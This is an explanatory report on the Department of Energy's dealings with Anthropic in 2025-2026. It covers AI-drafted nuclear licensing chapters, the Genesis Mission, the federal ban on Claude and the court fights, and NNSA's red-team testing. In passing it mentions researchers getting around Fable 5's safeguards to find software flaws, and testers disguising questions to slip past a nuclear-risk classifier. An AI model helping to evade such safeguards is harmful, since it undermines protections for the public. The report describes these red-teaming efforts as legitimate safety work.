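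DOE says experts remain in charge. When Idaho National Laboratory (2025) began using a Microsoft tool for licensing documents, the lab said the tool did no safety analysis and only assembled text for people to verify. The department's best evidence came in March 2026, from a test by two of its laboratories with Microsoft and a start-up called Everstar. Anthropic had no announced role in the test. Everstar's tool turned an existing safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor, written for DOE's own approval process, into a chapter of an application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors. It produced 208 pages in a day. The Department of Energy (2026) said a team would normally need four to six weeks, and cited a study suggesting that AI could cut both drafting and regulatory review times by up to 50%.

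An expert who checked the chapter praised its quality, but Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the expert thought it was what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", or first draft. The tool also had trouble telling a reactor's safety limits from its normal operating ranges. Guerra and Khlaaf feared this sort of error because both numbers can look plausible, and confusing them could lead an operator to run a reactor too close to danger. DOE noticed the problem in this case. The one-day figure covers only generating the document, and DOE did not say how long the expert's review took, so the test does not show whether checking uses up the time saved.

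Part of AI Now's case is out of date. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that GPT-4o and Claude each scored below 50% on an OpenAI test of short factual questions, but that test dates from 2024 and the models had to answer from memory. Developers have since released far stronger models, and Everstar's tool retrieves its source documents and cites them. Experts also wrote instructions for each step, requiring the tool to use only cited material and check its own work, much as a DOE laboratory might do with a Claude Skill.

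Their stronger argument is about understanding, and it does not depend on how accurate the tool is. It barely applies to the March test, because engineers had already done the safety analysis and the tool was mostly translating it for another regulator. It would apply much more to the next steps. The team hopes eventually to use AI to generate the preliminary safety analysis, and DOE's Genesis goals include using AI to "design, license, manufacture, construct, and operate reactors" at least twice as fast, with people in the loop. If a model did the original analysis, reviewers might approve a plant that nobody had thought through from the beginning.

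A ban on all generative AI seems too broad because it would also rule out using a model to find contradictions between documents, which DOE reports as one of the tool's strengths. Livermore is already trying something similar inside the weapons complex. Its staff use an AI model, which the laboratory does not name, to search and update the 1,400-page safety analysis for its plutonium facility. A narrower rule could allow such uses but require the operator's engineers to do the hazard analysis and defend it to the regulator without the model's help.

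### The Genesis Mission Consortium

On 9 February 2026 DOE created the Genesis Mission Consortium to turn the many statements of interest into projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes it as a single point of contact for companies, universities and the national laboratories. The consortium helps members find partners and respond to funding calls, handles agreements and tracks their results. TechWerx, a DOE-backed organisation run by the research institute RTI International, administers it.

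Its four working groups cover AI models, data, computing, and robotics. The "AI model development and validation" group comes closest to covering safety, but validation in science usually means checking that a model's predictions are right, and DOE did not mention testing for misuse.

RTI International said dozens of federal and industry partners were joining at the launch but did not name them, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was a founding member. Membership requires more of a company than the December memorandum appears to have required. According to the Institute for Progress, DOE expects members to contribute computing power, AI usage, expertise or other support, and offers access to its data, specialists and facilities in return. By July the consortium had 41 members from outside government, and the Department of Energy (2026) put partners' commitments at more than $800 million.

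## 2026: the order to stop using Anthropic and the company's return to the Genesis Mission

On 27 February 2026, less than three weeks after DOE created the Genesis Mission Consortium, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The order resulted from a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. It also applied to DOE, which had no known part in the dispute.

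### The dispute and each side's reasons

In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. It later demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person making the decision.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's lawsuit in San Francisco, described both positions at the start of her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). Anthropic argued that Claude was not ready for safe use in either role, while the Pentagon argued that it, rather than a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

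The Pentagon's view has some merit, since a supplier with a veto could delay an operation at a bad moment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a defence official's claim that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile, he replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called the account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

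The two limits may not have been the real obstacle to a deal. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. Anthropic's complaint was partly about enforcement. It said the Pentagon's last offer contained legal language that would let the department ignore the safeguards at will (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*).

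When Anthropic continued to refuse, Trump issued his order on social media. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to end all business with it. Anthropic replied that the designation could lawfully cover only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, as quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

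The dispute was over the surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, neither of which is DOE's business, so it does not explain why DOE should have to give up Claude. The Justice Department gave a broader reason in March, when it told the court that Anthropic's terms of service had become "unacceptable to the Executive Branch" on national security grounds, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026). Presumably the worry is that a company willing to restrict one agency might restrict another. That is reasonable for work on the nuclear stockpile, but it is a weak reason to stop a laboratory from using Claude to write ordinary code.

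### What DOE did

Reports disagreed about how quickly agencies had to act. O'Brien and Toropin wrote that most agencies had to stop immediately and only the Pentagon had six months. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* applied the six-month period to agencies in general. Agencies also responded differently. The Office of Personnel Management stopped using Claude shortly after the announcement. The health department disabled it and waited for formal guidance. The Treasury moved about 100 engineers to other companies' coding tools, while NASA planned to meet a six-month deadline.

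An NNSA spokesperson said on 6 March that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The spokesperson did not say whether any of these had stopped, and DOE did not answer FedScoop's questions about its plans.

The review had many uses of Claude to cover. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* listed two DOE laboratories with access to Claude, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley. DOE's public inventory of AI uses also showed coding pilots at Livermore, Idaho and Pacific Northwest, and staff elsewhere in the department used Claude to draft documents and search for information. Such inventories leave out national security work and most research, so they would not show NNSA's testing and would understate scientists' use of Claude.

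DOE still had Claude in July. "We were grandfathered in because we did purchase Claude in 2024", Dawn Zimmer, the department's chief information officer, said in FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity*. She said this gave DOE "some time to keep working with it". FedScoop added that agencies already using Claude had been given until the end of August to phase it out, but a court injunction had paused the process. Together, these accounts suggest that DOE kept its access throughout, although an individual laboratory may have suspended it for a while.

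The dispute showed DOE the danger of relying on one supplier, so the department set out to offer more models in Joulix, its suite of AI tools for employees. By July Joulix had Google's Gemini alongside Claude, and DOE was adding OpenAI's models. Zimmer said of Claude that "everybody wants it". She did not expect to add xAI's Grok, because few employees had asked for it.

### The effect on nuclear safety work

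In March 2026 an article in Fast Company argued that the order endangered nuclear safety research. The argument is strongest for NNSA's red-teaming. A ban on "using" Anthropic's technology could easily cover the copy of Claude that the agency tests on a classified system, and published accounts of the order mention no exception for safety tests. Because the public could still use Claude, ending the tests would not have reduced the risk, but it would have made the government less able to measure it.

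An exception for testing would have done little to weaken the administration's position. The administration objected to depending on a supplier that sets conditions, and an agency does not come to depend on a model by testing it for dangerous answers as it does by using it for daily work.

The argument is weaker for the nuclear classifier, which runs on Anthropic's own systems, so an order to federal agencies could not switch it off. But Anthropic could have lost NNSA's help in keeping the classifier current, for instance in updating the list of risk indicators when testers discover a new way of disguising a question.

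The closest thing to a government answer is the NNSA spokesperson's statement to Salem that DOE remained committed to technology that "protects America's energy and national security". The statement does not address whether losing access to Claude would harm nuclear safety. Tests of OpenAI's models reveal little about what Claude would tell someone trying to build a bomb, so the government would have given only a partial answer if it had replied that NNSA was free to work with other developers, as it already did with OpenAI at Los Alamos.

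It is unclear whether the testing stopped. The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes NNSA's evaluations as continuing. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has no nuclear section, which might mean that the tests had lapsed, or only that Anthropic had reorganised the document. It is just as unclear whether the classifier was still in use, although Anthropic had no obvious reason to turn it off because of a dispute with the Pentagon.

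### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts at once because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California case also covered the president's order to all agencies, so it was the important case for DOE.

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending both the supply-chain-risk designation and the president's order while the court decided whether they were lawful, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Lin delayed the injunction for a week to let the government appeal, and the Justice Department filed notice of appeal on 2 April, as Bloomberg's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026) reported. DOE posted the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* on its website, which suggests that the department considered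 itself bound by it.

Lin issued her final decision on 27 August, exactly six months after the president's order. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the official record meant to justify the government's actions "slim". She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). One of her reasons was that the government was itself using Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, and so could hardly have been sincere in calling the company a security threat.

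Lin struck down the designation that the Pentagon had made under a law protecting the defence industry, according to *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (Alder, 2026). She also struck down Hegseth's instruction to contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. That instruction could have caused trouble for DOE even without the president's order, because contractors run most of its laboratories and some also work for the military.

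In the second case, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. It upheld a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a law on government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

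The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, but it does not require DOE or any other civilian agency to do the same. Livermore and other DOE laboratories also carry out projects that the Pentagon pays for. Researchers on those projects would probably be safest avoiding Claude, while colleagues with DOE funding could keep using it.

### From restrictions to a $150 million pledge

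Anthropic's relations with the rest of the administration got worse before they improved. On 12 June, days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, so Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found that they could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find, and potentially exploit, flaws in software. The department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Fable 5 became widely available, but Anthropic could offer Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved.

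By September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was saying he trusted the company. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," he told Axios (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The next day Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, posted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. Curi also reported that Anthropic had given its co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealing with the White House, after personality differences between Amodei and officials had made the dispute worse.

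On 8 October Anthropic pledged $150 million to the Genesis Mission over three years. It would provide training, technical help and credits for using Claude to the more than 15 federal agencies that had joined the mission by then. The pledge was much firmer than the December 2025 agreement, which had mentioned no money.

The White House announced the pledge as part of $2.4 billion in commitments from 11 companies. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) listed the largest as Nvidia's $1 billion, AMD's $500 million and OpenAI's $200 million. Anthropic's share was about 6%. Some of the $2.4 billion was probably not new. The total from industry was only $2.5 billion in late November, so the October figure must include most of the $800 million that DOE had announced in July.

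A pledge of credits is also hard to value, because the company sets the price of what it gives away. In a federal purchasing agreement that followed on 27 October, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, obtained a 40% discount on Claude. If Anthropic's entire pledge consisted of credits at list price, agencies could buy the same usage for $90 million at that discount, and providing it might cost Anthropic even less.

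On the day of the president's order, GSA had ended its first agreement with Anthropic, which offered Claude to agencies for $1. GSA must have restored that agreement later, since Anthropic extended it to the end of October. Under the new terms, agencies pay for what they use, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). A laboratory can therefore try Claude cheaply, but its bill is hard to predict because a few heavy users can account for most of the cost.

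DOE had practical reasons to welcome Anthropic back. Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for the Genesis Mission by late November, and both chambers had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work. Spread evenly, Anthropic's pledge comes to $50 million a year, about a ninth of that. In *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026), the mission's director, Darío Gil, said "We are limited by funding" and gave this as a reason partnerships matter.

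### Results by December 2026

The mission's first-year milestones were mostly organisational. DOE unveiled its computing platform and made 278 initial awards to research teams. More of those teams included companies than included universities, national laboratories or nonprofits. Other agencies committed more than $5 billion, and the consortium grew to around 70 organisations by November. These milestones are not scientific results and do not show what Claude has contributed.

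It would be unfair to expect much from a two-month-old pledge, but Livermore's staff had been using Claude for more than a year, which is long enough for DOE to report some results. Gil said that preparing decades of scientific data for AI still takes "a huge amount of effort", an obstacle that better models will not remove quickly.

### Safety work and political standing

When Anthropic announced the classifier in 2025, it presented the project as an example of "voluntary public-private cooperation". That cooperation came into doubt in 2026 because DOE's review covered every contract and use, and the arrangement did not distinguish testing Claude from buying it. Neither side is known to have complained about the cooperation itself that year.

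DOE kept Claude because of an early purchase, strong demand from its staff and a lawsuit about retaliation. These protected the nuclear testing only unintentionally. Lin's injunction could stop the government from punishing Anthropic, but it could not require NNSA to test a model. If the agency had quietly ended the work to avoid trouble with the White House, Anthropic would have had little basis for a legal claim.

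The episode may also make companies less frank. Lutnick said he trusted Anthropic because it had done what the government asked. A developer that sells to the government and hopes to stay on "the right side" has a reason to play down a worrying test result or drop a limit that officials dislike. Simona Grossi, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told Alder that other businesses might avoid the company for fear of becoming the administration's next target. Developers could avoid adopting Anthropic's policies for the same reason.

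The appeals court accepted that a supplier's power to change how its model behaves can count as a security risk, yet many safeguards depend on that power. The nuclear classifier is a fairly easy case because NNSA helped design it and it targets members of the public. But a developer that wanted to add a similar control to a version for government users would now have to consider whether the Pentagon might treat it as sabotage.

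The relationship, which both parties wanted, recovered within eight months and proved more durable than the president's order had suggested. But the visible recovery was in sales and donated computing, where an interruption does the least lasting harm. Treasury's engineers switched to other coding tools within days, and the department said the change was easy. NNSA has no such substitute, because testing another company's model cannot show what Claude knows about nuclear weapons. Anthropic released two much stronger models in June, while the status of the tests was unclear.
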